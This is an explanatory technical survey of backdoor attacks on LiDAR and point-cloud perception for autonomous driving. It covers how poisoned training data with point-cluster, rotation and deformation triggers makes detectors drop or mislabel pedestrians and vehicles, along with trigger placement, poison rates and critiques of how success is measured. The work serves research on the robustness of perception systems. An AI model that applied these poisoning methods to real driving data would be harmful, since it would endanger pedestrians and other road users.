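# Backdoor triggers in LiDAR and 3D point-cloud perception for driving

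## How LiDAR perception works and what a backdoor in it is

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with pulses of laser light. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR sensor on the roof, and a neural network turns its measurements into a list of nearby cars, pedestrians and cyclists. These networks need large amounts of labelled data, which is expensive to collect. Developers therefore often use public datasets or accept recordings from drivers (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*).

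Anyone who contributes training data can tamper with it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a network learns from such poisoned data and that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. On other inputs the network works more or less normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues published the first such attack on a LiDAR detector, using objects on car roofs as triggers.

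### From laser pulses to points

A LiDAR sensor sends out a short infrared pulse and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so an object at distance d produces an echo after 2d/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. At 20 m, that is about 133 nanoseconds. A signal processor then finds a peak in the returning light, stores it as a point and discards the rest of the recording (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*). Each recorded echo is called a return, and the returns from one full turn of the sensor form a point cloud.

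Most LiDAR backdoor experiments use KITTI, a driving dataset from Karlsruhe, Germany. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it from a Volkswagen station wagon during the day in September and October 2011, as they describe in *Vision meets Robotics*. Their sensor was a Velodyne HDL-64E, mounted 1.73 m above the road. It had 64 lasers, each at its own fixed vertical angle, and the whole unit rotated ten times a second.

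For every firing the HDL-64E reports a rotation angle, a distance to the nearest 0.2 cm and an intensity between 0 and 255. Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual* gives the conversion to coordinates. Leaving out small factory corrections for each laser, a return at distance d, rotation angle θ and vertical angle φ becomes the point

x = d cos φ sin θ, y = d cos φ cos θ, z = d sin φ.

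A KITTI scan holds about 120,000 such points, each with x, y, z and a reflectance value.

Intensity depends on the material, the angle at which the beam strikes it, and distance. Velodyne's software compensates for distance so that a reference target gives a roughly uniform reading, but the material still has a large effect. The manual gives the sensor's range as 120 m for cars and foliage, which reflect about 80% of the light, but only 50 m for pavement, which reflects about 10%. If no echo comes back, the sensor records no point. Kim and Kaur (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that a LiDAR system treats such a gap as an absence of objects, even if the cause was an absorbing or transparent surface.

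### Classifiers, detectors and how they read points

A classifier receives the point cloud of a single object, either already cut out of its scene or sampled from a computer model, and gives it one label. A detector receives the whole scene and must determine how many objects it contains. It outputs a set of 3D boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading and confidence score.

The first point-cloud backdoors targeted classifiers and used small clusters of points added to an object as triggers. Detectors are harder to attack for three reasons. A street scene contains many objects, but the trigger should affect only one of them. The number of points on that object changes as the vehicles move. The attacker also has to decide what should happen to the object's bounding box as well as its label.

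A point cloud has no natural order and no grid, so the standard networks for images do not fit it directly. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this by processing the points themselves. PointNet passes every point through the same small network h, which turns its coordinates into K numbers, or features. It then keeps, for each of the K features, only the largest value that any point produced. This step is max-pooling, and it gives the same result whatever order the points come in. A final network computes the class scores from those K maxima:

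f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max h(xᵢ) ), with the maximum taken separately for each feature.

Since each maximum can come from a single point, at most K points determine the output. Qi and colleagues call these the critical point set. Deleting any other point does not change the output, and adding a point has no effect unless its value exceeds the existing maximum in at least one feature. PointNet therefore tolerates a good deal of random noise. The same property makes a trigger possible, because a few added points can change the output if training has given them large feature values.

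Detectors for driving more often sort the points into cells first. VoxelNet divides space into small 3D cells called voxels, applies a PointNet inside each one and combines the results with 3D convolutions, which compare neighbouring voxels. That made it slow, at 4.4 scans a second. A later detector, SECOND, reached 20 scans a second.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) drops the vertical divisions and groups points into full-height columns, or pillars, 0.16 m on a side. It runs a simplified PointNet on each pillar, then arranges the results as an image seen from above, which an ordinary image network can process at 62 scans a second. To limit computation, it keeps at most 12,000 pillars per scan and 100 points per pillar, and discards any excess at random.

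Older designs such as PIXOR also use a bird's-eye-view grid, but with hand-chosen features. For example, a cell might record whether it contains any points and their average height.

The published attacks cover several of these designs. Zhang and colleagues attacked PIXOR. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) attacked VoxelNet, SECOND, PointPillars and MVX-Net, a fusion model that combines LiDAR with camera images. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) attacked PointPillars and SECOND.

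### How many returns a trigger produces

A physical trigger can only work if the sensor records enough of it. The number of returns follows from the sensor's angular resolution. If neighbouring pulses are Δθ apart horizontally and Δφ apart vertically, in radians, then at distance d each pulse covers a patch of about d²·Δθ·Δφ. An object that shows an area A to the sensor gives roughly

N ≈ A / (d² · Δθ · Δφ)

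returns. Doubling the distance divides the count by four.

The horizontal step of KITTI's sensor was probably 0.1728°, although Geiger and colleagues and the manual's main specifications list 0.09°. The step depends on how fast the unit spins, and a table in the manual gives 0.0864° at five turns a second and 0.1728° at ten, the speed used for KITTI. The size of the scans also supports the larger value, since a step of 0.1728° allows about 133,000 points per turn, slightly more than the roughly 120,000 in a KITTI scan, whereas 0.09° would allow 256,000.

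The upper 32 lasers are spaced 1/3° apart vertically, and the lower 32 are spaced 1/2° apart. At distances of 10 m or more, the upper lasers cover everything higher than about 0.3 m above the road, so the 1/3° spacing applies to anything on a car's roof or rear window.

The table applies these steps to two triggers from the literature. One is a ball of 0.4 m radius, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested, which has a cross-section of 0.50 m². The other is the 0.2 m by 0.3 m plate that Chaturvedi and colleagues used, which has an area of 0.06 m² and faces the sensor.

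| Distance | Spacing of returns (horizontal × vertical) | Ball, 0.4 m radius | Plate, 0.2 × 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.0 × 5.8 cm | 286 | 34 |
| 20 m | 6.0 × 11.6 cm | 72 | 9 |
| 40 m | 12.1 × 23.3 cm | 18 | 2 |

These estimates assume thin beams and surfaces that always reflect. They would be about 50% higher with the 0.09° figure and 64 beams spread evenly over 26.8°. They would be a sixth lower with the 0.4° vertical step listed in Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3* data sheet, which covers a later version of the sensor. Neither change affects how the counts fall with distance.

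An object's position also affects how much of it the sensor detects. The highest beam points 2° upwards, so at 10 m it passes about 2.1 m above the road. A ball of this size on the roof of a car 1.5 m high reaches 2.3 m, so the sensor would miss roughly the top fifth of its visible area. At 40 m, the plate is close to the limit of what the sensor can register. If the plate's short side is vertical, it can fit between two rows of beams and give no return.

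Returns from the car grow sparser with distance at the same rate. A flat rear 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high would give about five times as many returns as the ball and forty times as many as the plate at any distance. The trigger does lose detail as it gets farther away, since nine points can still suggest a small flat patch but two are too few.

Results on KITTI may not carry over to a sensor with fewer beams. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the other dataset that appears often in this research, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million labelled boxes. About a fifth of it was filmed in rain and an eighth at night. The cars carried six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR with 32 beams spread over 40°. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 1.3° apart, four times the spacing of KITTI's upper lasers. The rows would then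 be 45 cm apart at 20 m, and the plate could fit between them in either orientation.

KITTI is smaller and older, with 7,481 labelled training frames that researchers usually split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Its detection benchmark covers cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It was still in use in September 2026, when the maintainers of the KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite asked users to resubmit recent results after a server restoration.

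### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Chaturvedi and colleagues write the training of a backdoored detector as the sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that grows with the model's errors. Training searches for the network weights θ that minimise

mean over clean samples of L(f_θ(x), y) + mean over poisoned samples of L(f_θ(x′), y*).

Here f_θ is the detector, x is a clean scan and y is its correct labels. The poisoned scan x′ contains the trigger, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The clean term keeps the model accurate on normal scans, and the poisoned term trains it to output y* when the trigger is present. A network can satisfy both terms at once because the trigger distinguishes poisoned scans from clean ones.

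The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but an attacker who only supplies data cannot set these weights. In ordinary training on a mixed dataset, the poisoned term is weighted in proportion to the number of poisoned samples.

That share is the poison rate. In driving data, a sample is normally a frame, meaning one scan with its labels. A frame can hold many vehicles, so the poison rate alone does not determine how many triggered objects the model trains on. Parsons and Li poison 0.5% of 3,260 frames, or 16 frames, with one trigger in each. In one of their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues poison 14% of the training set and put triggers on two-thirds of the vehicles in every poisoned frame.

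Most of the attacks on detectors use dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the annotations. The effect of a false annotation depends on the detector's loss. PointPillars, for example, starts from a dense set of preset candidate boxes. One part of its loss covers whether each candidate contains an object, and another measures how far the predicted position, size and angle are from the labelled box. If the attacker deletes the label of a car with a trigger on it, the candidates around that car become examples of empty road, and training lowers their object scores. If the attacker keeps the label but shrinks its box, the model still learns to detect the car but learns the wrong size. Clean-label poisoning leaves every annotation correct, so y* is the same as y and the attacker has to associate the trigger with a class by other means.

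Attackers usually cannot inspect the model they want to corrupt, so they may train a surrogate model and use it to design the trigger. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, and they use a surrogate to find the spot on the roof where the trigger most changes the features of the car. Parsons and Li assume no such knowledge. They chose 3DSSD, a surrogate that processes points directly, partly because sorting points into voxels or pillars is an abrupt step that blocks the gradients needed to adjust a trigger's shape.

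Two other attacks can produce the same visible failure. An adversarial example leaves training alone: the attacker searches for a changed input on which a normally trained model gives a wrong answer. In the notation of *LiDAttack* (2024), it is an input D_adv for which the output M(D_adv) differs from the true labels y*. (The symbol y* there means the truth, whereas in the training formula above it means the attacker's chosen output.)

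Laser spoofing targets the sensor while it is running. The attacker fires infrared pulses at the sensor's own wavelength, creating false points or, in a jamming attack, overwhelming the real echoes. Spoofing requires active equipment in the sensor's line of sight, while a backdoor trigger can be a passive object.

Backdoors and adversarial examples are easy to confuse in an experiment, since a large object on a car's roof might also hide the car from a model trained without poisoned data. To tell the two apart, experimenters need to test such a model with the same object as a control.

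### What attackers aim for and how researchers count success

Attacks on LiDAR detectors have had three goals: to make an object disappear, give it a box of the wrong size, or give it the wrong class. Papers tend to report an attack success rate (ASR) for their chosen goal, but they count successes so differently that equal rates can mean very different things.

For disappearance attacks, Zhang and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of target vehicles that the backdoored model does not detect when the trigger is present. They treat every vehicle in 100 validation frames as a target, so a distant or half-hidden car that the model would have missed anyway counts as a success. Chaturvedi and colleagues count the proportion of boxes that vanish when the trigger is active. That wording suggests they compare against the boxes present beforehand, which would be a stricter test.

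For resizing, Chaturvedi and colleagues define ASR as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, not as a share of cases. A value of 90% would mean that boxes lost nine-tenths of their size, but it would not show how many vehicles were affected or how evenly. It should not be averaged with, or ranked against, a disappearance rate.

A wrong-class attack must make the detector miss the true object and report an object of the attacker's class in its place. Parsons and Li, who try to make detectors report pedestrians and cyclists as cars, measure this with three rates. The misclassification success rate is the share of triggers for which the person is no longer detected and a car prediction appears within 3 m of the trigger's centre. They exclude predictions that overlap a real car, so that nearby traffic does not inflate the rate. The disappearance rate is the share of triggers for which the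 person is no longer detected and no car appears. The total disruption rate is the sum of the two.

The 3 m radius is generous. A typical car in KITTI is about 3.9 m long, so a false car can count as replacing a pedestrian even when its centre is most of a car's length away. The main results also include predictions with confidence scores as low as 0.1, which a driving system might well ignore.

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the model always performs badly, because the developer would notice. So researchers also test the poisoned model on data without triggers and compare it with a benign model. Zhang and colleagues report the difference in recall, the share of real objects that a model finds. Recall does not count false alarms, so it would not reveal a backdoor that made the model detect nonexistent cars in data without triggers.

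Mean average precision (mAP) accounts for both false detections and missed objects. For each class, it summarises how precise the detections are as the model finds more of the objects, then averages over the classes. Parsons and Li report the change in mAP from a benign baseline. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that their poisoned models score about 90% mAP on clean data. That score shows that the models still work, but working out how much the poisoning lowered it requires the score of the same detector trained the same way on clean data.

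The datasets also differ in when a predicted box counts as correct. For cars, KITTI requires an intersection over union of at least 0.7. This is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover. A box with the right centre and heading fails if each side is 12% too short, since 0.88³ is about 0.68. nuScenes instead measures the distance on the ground between the predicted and true centres, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A backdoor that shrank the predicted box of every triggered car to a fraction of its size without moving its centre would sharply lower the KITTI score for those cars, but could leave their average precision on nuScenes unchanged.

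## Clusters of points added to an object

The simplest trigger for a point cloud is a small group of extra points next to an object. Two research groups attacked classifiers this way, and each described its attack as the first backdoor for 3D point clouds. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian carrying a ball, whom the backdoored classifier labels as a car. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also uses a ball, but its tests cover only computer models of single objects.

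### What the trigger consists of

If X is the set of points on the object, Xiang and colleagues write the poisoned version as

X′ = X ∪ V, with V = {u₁ + c, …, uₘ + c}.

V is the cluster of m added points, and Xiang and colleagues use 32 points in most of their tests. The vectors u₁ to uₘ set the cluster's shape, and c sets its position relative to the object. The object keeps all its own points. In the simplest case, the cluster has the same shape and position in every poisoned sample. But a scanner would not record a real ball as exactly the same points twice, so for three of their four shapes, Xiang and colleagues generate new random points for each sample and keep only the position fixed.

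Triggers for image classifiers usually change many pixel values slightly or overwrite a small patch. Both methods rely on a grid of fixed positions, such as the bottom right corner. A point cloud has no fixed positions, so its tenth point may lie on the leg of a chair in one file and on the back in another.

Deleting or shifting points makes it hard to give all the poisoned samples a common pattern, because the result depends on which points the object had to begin with. Added points avoid this problem because their coordinates alone define them. An attacker can also place them anywhere. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) observe in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that an attacker can move a point by any amount, but can change a pixel's value only within a fixed range.

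### Choosing the cluster's position and shape

Xiang and colleagues consider an attacker who contributes to the training data a developer collects from the public. The attacker doesn't know the developer's network or the other contributors' data, but can collect similar objects independently. Each attack has one source class and one target class. For instance, the attacker may want the classifier to label humans as vehicles when the cluster is present.

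The attacker first trains a surrogate classifier, a PointNet, on a small dataset. The next step is to find a position where a single added point makes the surrogate slightly more inclined towards the target class t. Among the positions that achieve this, the attacker wants the one closest to the source-class objects:

minimise the mean of d(c, X), subject to: mean of p(t | X ∪ {c}) ≥ ε₀ + ε.

Here d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of the object, p is the surrogate's probability for the target class, and ε₀ is the mean of that probability without the added point. Xiang and colleagues set ε to 0.02, so the point only has to raise the mean probability by two percentage points, even if the surrogate still classifies the object correctly. This small shift of the poisoned samples towards the target class should make the false label easier for the victim model to learn.

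The search starts from a random position and follows the gradient of the surrogate's output. The algorithm increases the weight on staying close to the objects whenever the probability condition holds and decreases it otherwise. Xiang and colleagues repeat the search from ten starting positions and keep the best result.

The cluster's distance from the object matters because a classifier receives only the points inside the object's bounding box. In a test on one class pair, chair to toilet, larger values of ε generally raised the ASR but moved the cluster farther from the chair. With ε at 0.005, the cluster was very close to the chair and the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

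Xiang and colleagues tried four trigger shapes: evenly spaced points on a sphere, random points on a sphere, random points throughout a ball, and half a sphere in a random orientation, which imitates the side of a ball that faces a scanner. They adjusted the size of the three random shapes for each object so that the trigger points were about as far apart as the object's own points. This makes the cluster harder to detect with filters that remove stray points. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) later criticised inserted triggers for being easy to detect with such filters.

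Finally, the attacker adds the cluster to a few source-class objects, labels them as the target class and contributes them to the training data.

### Success rates on CAD models and KITTI objects

Xiang and colleagues tested the attack on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories, and on objects cut out of KITTI scans. For ModelNet40, they chose seven class pairs, including chair to toilet and airplane to wardrobe. The attacker added 15 poisoned samples to the developer's 8,843 clean ones, a poison rate of 0.17%. For KITTI, the researchers sorted the objects into humans and vehicles and tested attacks from each class to the other. The attacker added 30 poisoned samples to the developer's 1,800 clean ones, a poison rate of 1.6%.

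The attacked classifiers were PointNet and two later networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet++ extracts features from small neighbourhoods and then from progressively larger ones. DGCNN links each point to nearby points and computes features from the links. ASR here means the share of source-class test objects that the classifier assigns to the target class when the cluster is present. The ranges below cover the four shapes.

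| Victim network | ModelNet40, mean of seven pairs | KITTI, human to vehicle | KITTI, vehicle to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 94.0–96.0% | 91.2–99.4% | 87.3–91.2% |
| PointNet++ | 93.7–96.9% | 87.6–99.1% | 87.6–92.7% |
| DGCNN | 93.2–96.1% | 94.9–99.7% | 90.6–95.5% |

Accuracy on clean objects never fell more than 1.3 percentage points below that of an unpoisoned network. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples for three class pairs, and eight samples were enough for an ASR above 80% on all three.

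The cluster's position mattered more than its shape, which made little difference. In another test of the chair-to-toilet attack, Xiang and colleagues tried 50 random positions at the same average distance from the chairs as the optimised one. The best had a 91% success rate, against 94% for the optimised position, and some did much worse. An attacker could therefore succeed without a surrogate model, but less reliably.

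Xiang and colleagues did not report how often the same clusters fool a cleanly trained classifier. A related experiment suggests that the KITTI results come from the poisoning. For each test object, they searched for 32 added points that would make the surrogate choose the target class, then showed the altered objects to clean PointNet++ and DGCNN classifiers. This worked at most 1.3% of the time on KITTI, but up to 45% of the time for one ModelNet40 pair, vase to curtain. Part of the reported ASR for some ModelNet40 pairs might therefore not depend on the backdoor.

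### PointBA's ball

Li and colleagues call their cluster an interaction trigger because it represents a second object close to the first. (*PointBA* also contains a rotation trigger and a variant that leaves the labels correct.) Their cluster replaces some of the object's points, which keeps the total constant:

X′ = (I − D)X + DB.

In this formula, X is a table with one row of coordinates per point, B holds points on the ball, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each point to be replaced and a 0 for the rest. At most 5% of the points may change, which is 51 out of 1,024.

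Li and colleagues scale every object to fit a cube with sides of length 1, then put a ball of radius 0.05 in a corner of the cube, at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), without searching for a good position. They add the ball to objects from any class except the target and relabel those objects as the target class. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was between 97% and 100% on three sets of CAD models (ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart) and four networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointCNN). When they tried each of the ten ModelNet10 classes as the target for PointNet++, the ASR was between 95.8% and 98.5%.

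| | Xiang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Added to the object's points | Replaces up to 5% of them |
| Position | Optimised for each class pair | Fixed corner of the cube |
| Objects affected | One source class | All classes |
| Poisoned samples, ModelNet40 | 15 | About 490 |
| Surrogate model | Needed | Not needed |
| ASR, ModelNet40 | 87–100% | 97–100% |

*PointBA* used about 33 times as many poisoned samples, so its higher rates do not show that its trigger is better. Li and colleagues' formula for ASR, taken literally, also counts test objects that already belong to the target class, which would raise the rate slightly.

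Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *STONE*, retested this kind of ball with fewer poisoned samples and only 1% of the object's points. At a poison rate of 1%, its ASR against PointNet was still at least 99.9% on the same three datasets. They then used four balls in different parts of the cube, each linked to its own target class. With about 25 poisoned ModelNet40 samples per class, the average ASR on that dataset ranged from 94.4% to 97.5%, depending on the network. These figures somewhat favour the attacker, because Shan and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest sum of clean accuracy and ASR, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not do. In the one case where they also selected by clean accuracy alone, the ASR was 94.2% instead of 95.6%.

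The four balls were identical, so the networks must have learned their positions. Shan and colleagues tested this further by training PointNet with a ball near one corner of the cube and then moving it towards the opposite corner. The ASR fell from nearly 100% to about 5% after the ball moved 0.26, or 0.35 according to the coordinates they list. Li and colleagues found that random shifts hardly mattered, but they had also shifted the ball during training. An attacker who cannot control an object's exact position would need to vary that position in the poisoned data.

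### Why a few points can determine the output

PointNet's max-pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature, explains how so small a cluster can change the label. Consider an invented PointNet with just three features, A, B and C, and a chair of 1,024 points:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value among the chair's points | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Values of one trigger point | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
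| Result of max-pooling with the trigger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose the final network computes a chair score of 2A + B and a toilet score of A + 4C. Adding the trigger to the chair leaves its chair score at 2.6 but raises its toilet score from 1.3 to 4.5. The chair's 1,024 points cannot offset the new one, because none of them has a higher value for C. Another 31 points with the same values would not change the scores, but they would be useful as spares if the developer's software discarded some.

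Averaging would give a different result. If the chair's points had a mean of 0.05 for C, one trigger point would raise the mean by less than 0.001, and 32 would raise it by about 0.026.

Placing the cluster away from the object's surface can help the attacker. Each feature is high in some regions of space and low in others. Where clean objects have points, their correct labels limit the feature values that the network can learn. The empty space beside an object is less constrained, so the poisoned samples can raise a feature there without much effect on clean accuracy. This may partly explain why the ASR rose as Xiang and colleagues allowed the cluster to move away from the chair. However, the same change also moved the poisoned samples closer to the target class, and their experiment does not separate the two effects.

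Xiang and colleagues examined one poisoned training sample from each of their 36 attacks on PointNet. In every sample, the points that determined the network's output included some from the cluster. Qi and colleagues had found that PointNet, if it had seen outliers in training, could stay more than 80% accurate when a fifth of the points were random outliers. Their training labels were correct, so the network learned to disregard the extra points, whereas with poisoned labels it learns to rely on them.

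Clean networks are also sensitive to single points. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) fooled popular models almost every time by shifting one point, but they had to search for a suitable shift. With a backdoor, a position chosen in advance works on nearly every object in a class.

Replacing max-pooling might not prevent these attacks. PointCNN handles unordered points by learning how to arrange them, yet Li and colleagues' ball still achieved at least 97% against it. Averaging was also less accurate than max-pooling in Qi and colleagues' tests on ModelNet40, at 83.8% compared with 87.1%. A median, which should ignore a few extreme values, did worst against adversarial examples in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020), even after training on such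 examples. PointNet classified 7.5% of them correctly with a median, 16.1% with a maximum and 25.1% with a sum. These attacks could move every point slightly, so the ranking might differ for a compact cluster.

### Attachments, hidden clusters and clusters inside objects

A cluster may look like something that belongs on the object, such as a backpack on a pedestrian or a box on a car. The false label in training makes it a trigger, regardless of its appearance. If the clean data contain many pedestrians with backpacks in the same place, their correct labels will counteract the backdoor. With few such examples, an ordinary backpack might activate it. Xiang and colleagues found that random arrangements of points worked about as well as a regular sphere, which makes accidental activation plausible, but they did not test other objects in the same position.

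Added points can mislead even an unpoisoned classifier. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) found that for some classes, adding a single point close to the objects makes the classifier give most of them the same wrong label. They call this an intrinsic backdoor and think it probably arises when two classes are similar. A high success rate between similar classes, such as night stand and table, is therefore weaker evidence of a learned backdoor than one between dissimilar classes, such as airplane and wardrobe.

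Occlusion can remove the trigger. If a pedestrian's body hides the ball from the sensor, the ball produces no returns and the classifier receives only the pedestrian's points. The published experiments avoid this problem because they insert the points digitally. Xiang and colleagues rotate the KITTI objects into alignment and put the cluster in the same place on each, even where the object would block the sensor's view of it.

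The half-sphere is the most realistic of their shapes, but it faces a random direction and may point away from the sensor. A real ball would also hide some of the points behind it. The formula X ∪ V keeps those points, while Li and colleagues remove points at random rather than the ones the ball would cover.

Both definitions allow a cluster to be inside the object. CAD models have points only on their surfaces, so a cluster in the hollow interior may be as distinctive to PointNet as one outside. Xiang and colleagues' search could in principle choose such a position, because it measures only the distance to the nearest point, not which side of the surface the cluster is on. An attacker with access to the files could use an interior cluster, but LiDAR pulses cannot pass through a car's bodywork, so a physical version would have to be visible through a window.

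### What these experiments show about driving

ModelNet40 is well suited to showing that a network can learn to associate a trigger with a label from very few samples. Its objects are complete, aligned and evenly covered with points, with no ground, neighbouring objects or distance from a sensor. A driving system, by contrast, must find an object before classifying it, and its LiDAR captures only the side facing the sensor.

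Li and colleagues' ball has a radius equal to 5% of the cube's side. If the same scale applies in all three directions, the radius at real size would be 9 cm for a pedestrian 1.8 m tall and about 20 cm for a car 3.9 m long, so one physical ball would not match the trigger on both.

The KITTI test is closer to driving because its objects consist of real LiDAR returns, but Xiang and colleagues kept only objects with at least 256 points. The earlier estimate for KITTI's sensor implies that a pedestrian showing an area of 0.5 by 1.7 m produces that many returns only within about 14 m, and the rear of a car only within about 23 m. The results are therefore weak evidence about more distant traffic.

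The trigger was also large relative to the object. Xiang and colleagues reduced each KITTI object to 256 points before adding the cluster, so 32 extra points made up a ninth of the total, compared with 1.5% on ModelNet40. The half-sphere has about 16 points, a sixteenth as many as the object. To produce a sixteenth as many returns as the same pedestrian, a real ball would have to be about 26 cm across, slightly larger than a football; for the rear of a car, it would have to be about 44 cm across. Nobody scanned a real ball in either study.

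Finally, the KITTI classifier had only two output classes, and the researchers had already cut out each object using its labelled box. A detector could instead ignore the ball, report it as a separate object or enlarge the pedestrian's box. *Information Blackhole* (2026) notes that most research on point-cloud backdoors still concerns classifiers. Parsons and Li applied the idea to detectors by adding a cluster to the full scan. They had to give each added point an intensity as well as a position, which neither of the 2021 attacks required.

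## Rotations and deformations as triggers

A trigger does not have to add anything to an object. An attacker can instead move the points that are already there, using the same rule G in every poisoned sample, and then change the label:

X′ = {G(x) : x ∈ X}.

The number of points stays the same, and no separate cluster appears beside the object.

A global linear change, such as rotating, enlarging or slanting an object, multiplies every point by the same 3 × 3 matrix. A local nonlinear change moves points differently depending on where they lie on the object, so one side of a car might bulge while the other stays flat. An attacker could also leave the coordinates unchanged and shift another recorded value, such as intensity, as in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024).

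### Rotating the whole object

The orientation trigger in *PointBA* is the simplest of these attacks. Li and colleagues rotate each poisoned object about the z-axis by a fixed angle ω and relabel it as the target class. A point (x, y, z) moves to

x′ = x cos ω − y sin ω, y′ = x sin ω + y cos ω, z′ = z.

In the main tests, the rotation angle ω is 10°, which moves each point by about 17% of its distance from the axis. On a car 3.9 m long, this rotation would move the middle of the front bumper 34 cm sideways.

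With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93.1% and 100% on the same datasets and networks that Li and colleagues used for the ball trigger. The ASR was similar for rotations of 20° (93.6%) and 40° (93.2%), but only 27.9% at the smallest angle tested.

A rotation this small can work as a trigger because the objects in these datasets are aligned. If every clean chair faces the same way, chairs turned by 10° appear in training only with the false label, and the rotation is the only unusual thing about them. In a dataset where chairs faced in all directions, the rotation would no longer distinguish poisoned chairs from clean ones.

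### Rotations with errors in them

A true rotation matrix R satisfies R·Rᵀ = I, the identity matrix. It therefore leaves the distance between any two points unchanged. Fan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Be Careful with Rotation*, use a matrix that breaks this rule. They start from I, which changes nothing, and add a matrix N of small errors:

p′ = (I + N)p.

The NRBdoor attack uses a noisy rotation as its trigger. The NRBdoor paper describes this trigger as natural because software often estimates rotations by matching points between scans, and wrong matches or calibration errors make the estimated rotation matrix slightly inaccurate.

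In NRBdoor, the attacker chooses a total amount of noise, such as 0.4, instead of a set angle, then divides it into units of 0.1 and scatters them at random over the nine entries of N. The search favours off-diagonal entries because diagonal entries mostly stretch or shrink the object, and networks tend to ignore changes of scale. Fan and colleagues generate 20 candidates this way. They then pick one at random, poison 5% of the data with it, train the victim network briefly and record the ASR. They keep the best candidate after five such trials, so at least 15 of the 20 are never tested. The search also requires training the victim's network, although the attacker supposedly controls only the data, so in practice the attacker would need a surrogate network.

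*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026), which compares several of these attacks, gives the matrix it used for NRBdoor. Written out, it is

x′ = x + 0.1y + 0.2z, y′ = 0.9y, z′ = 0.1x + z.

With x pointing forwards, y sideways and z upwards, this transformation makes a car 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high 16 cm narrower. The front end rises by about 20 cm and the rear end drops by the same amount, while the roof slides 30 cm forwards relative to the floor. The volume falls by 12%. No movement of a rigid car could do this, so the "noisy rotation" is actually a deformation. A slant of 0.2 corresponds to an error of about 11°, which would be very large for a calibrated sensor.

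On ModelNet40, the ASR was above 93% for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. For DGCNN it was 97.1%, compared with 97.5% for Li and colleagues' plain rotation, so adding noise did not help there. It did help on meshes, which describe an object as a surface of connected polygons. Fan and colleagues tried ten random pure rotations against the mesh network MeshCNN and got an average ASR of 8.3%, while a noisy rotation achieved 100%. Pure rotations probably did poorly because MeshCNN works with angles and length ratios, which they do not change.

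### IRBA's weighted local transformation

Gao and colleagues wanted a deformation that ordinary variations in the training data would be unlikely to reproduce. Their attack, IRBA, uses a three-step method that other researchers had developed to add variety to training data.

1. **Choose anchor points.** The algorithm picks a random point on the object, then repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the anchors over the whole surface. Gao and colleagues use 16.

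2. **Transform the object around each anchor.** For anchor aⱼ, every point x moves to Tⱼ(x) = RS(x − aⱼ) + aⱼ. The matrix R rotates by 5° about each of the three axes in turn, and S enlarges by a factor of 5. The result is 16 enlarged and rotated copies of the object, each centred on a different anchor.

3. **Blend the copies.** Each point's final position is a weighted average of its positions in the 16 copies, and nearby anchors count for more:

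x̂ = Σ Kⱼ(x) Tⱼ(x) / Σ Kⱼ(x), with Kⱼ(x) = exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2h²).

The bandwidth h controls how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance. At h = 0.5, an anchor one unit from a point has 14% of the weight of an anchor at that point.

All the anchors share the same R and S, so it may not be obvious why the result is nonlinear. The formula can be rearranged as

x̂ = RSx + (I − RS) ā(x),

where ā(x) is the weighted mean of the anchors as seen from x. With equal weights, ā would be the same for every point, and the 16 copies would merge into one ordinary rotation and enlargement. The Gaussian weights make ā vary across the object, and this variation bends it.

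Five points on a line illustrate the effect, with anchors at 0 and 1, no rotation, an enlargement of 2 and h = 0.5.

| Original position | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After blending | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| Rescaled to the original length | 0 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 |

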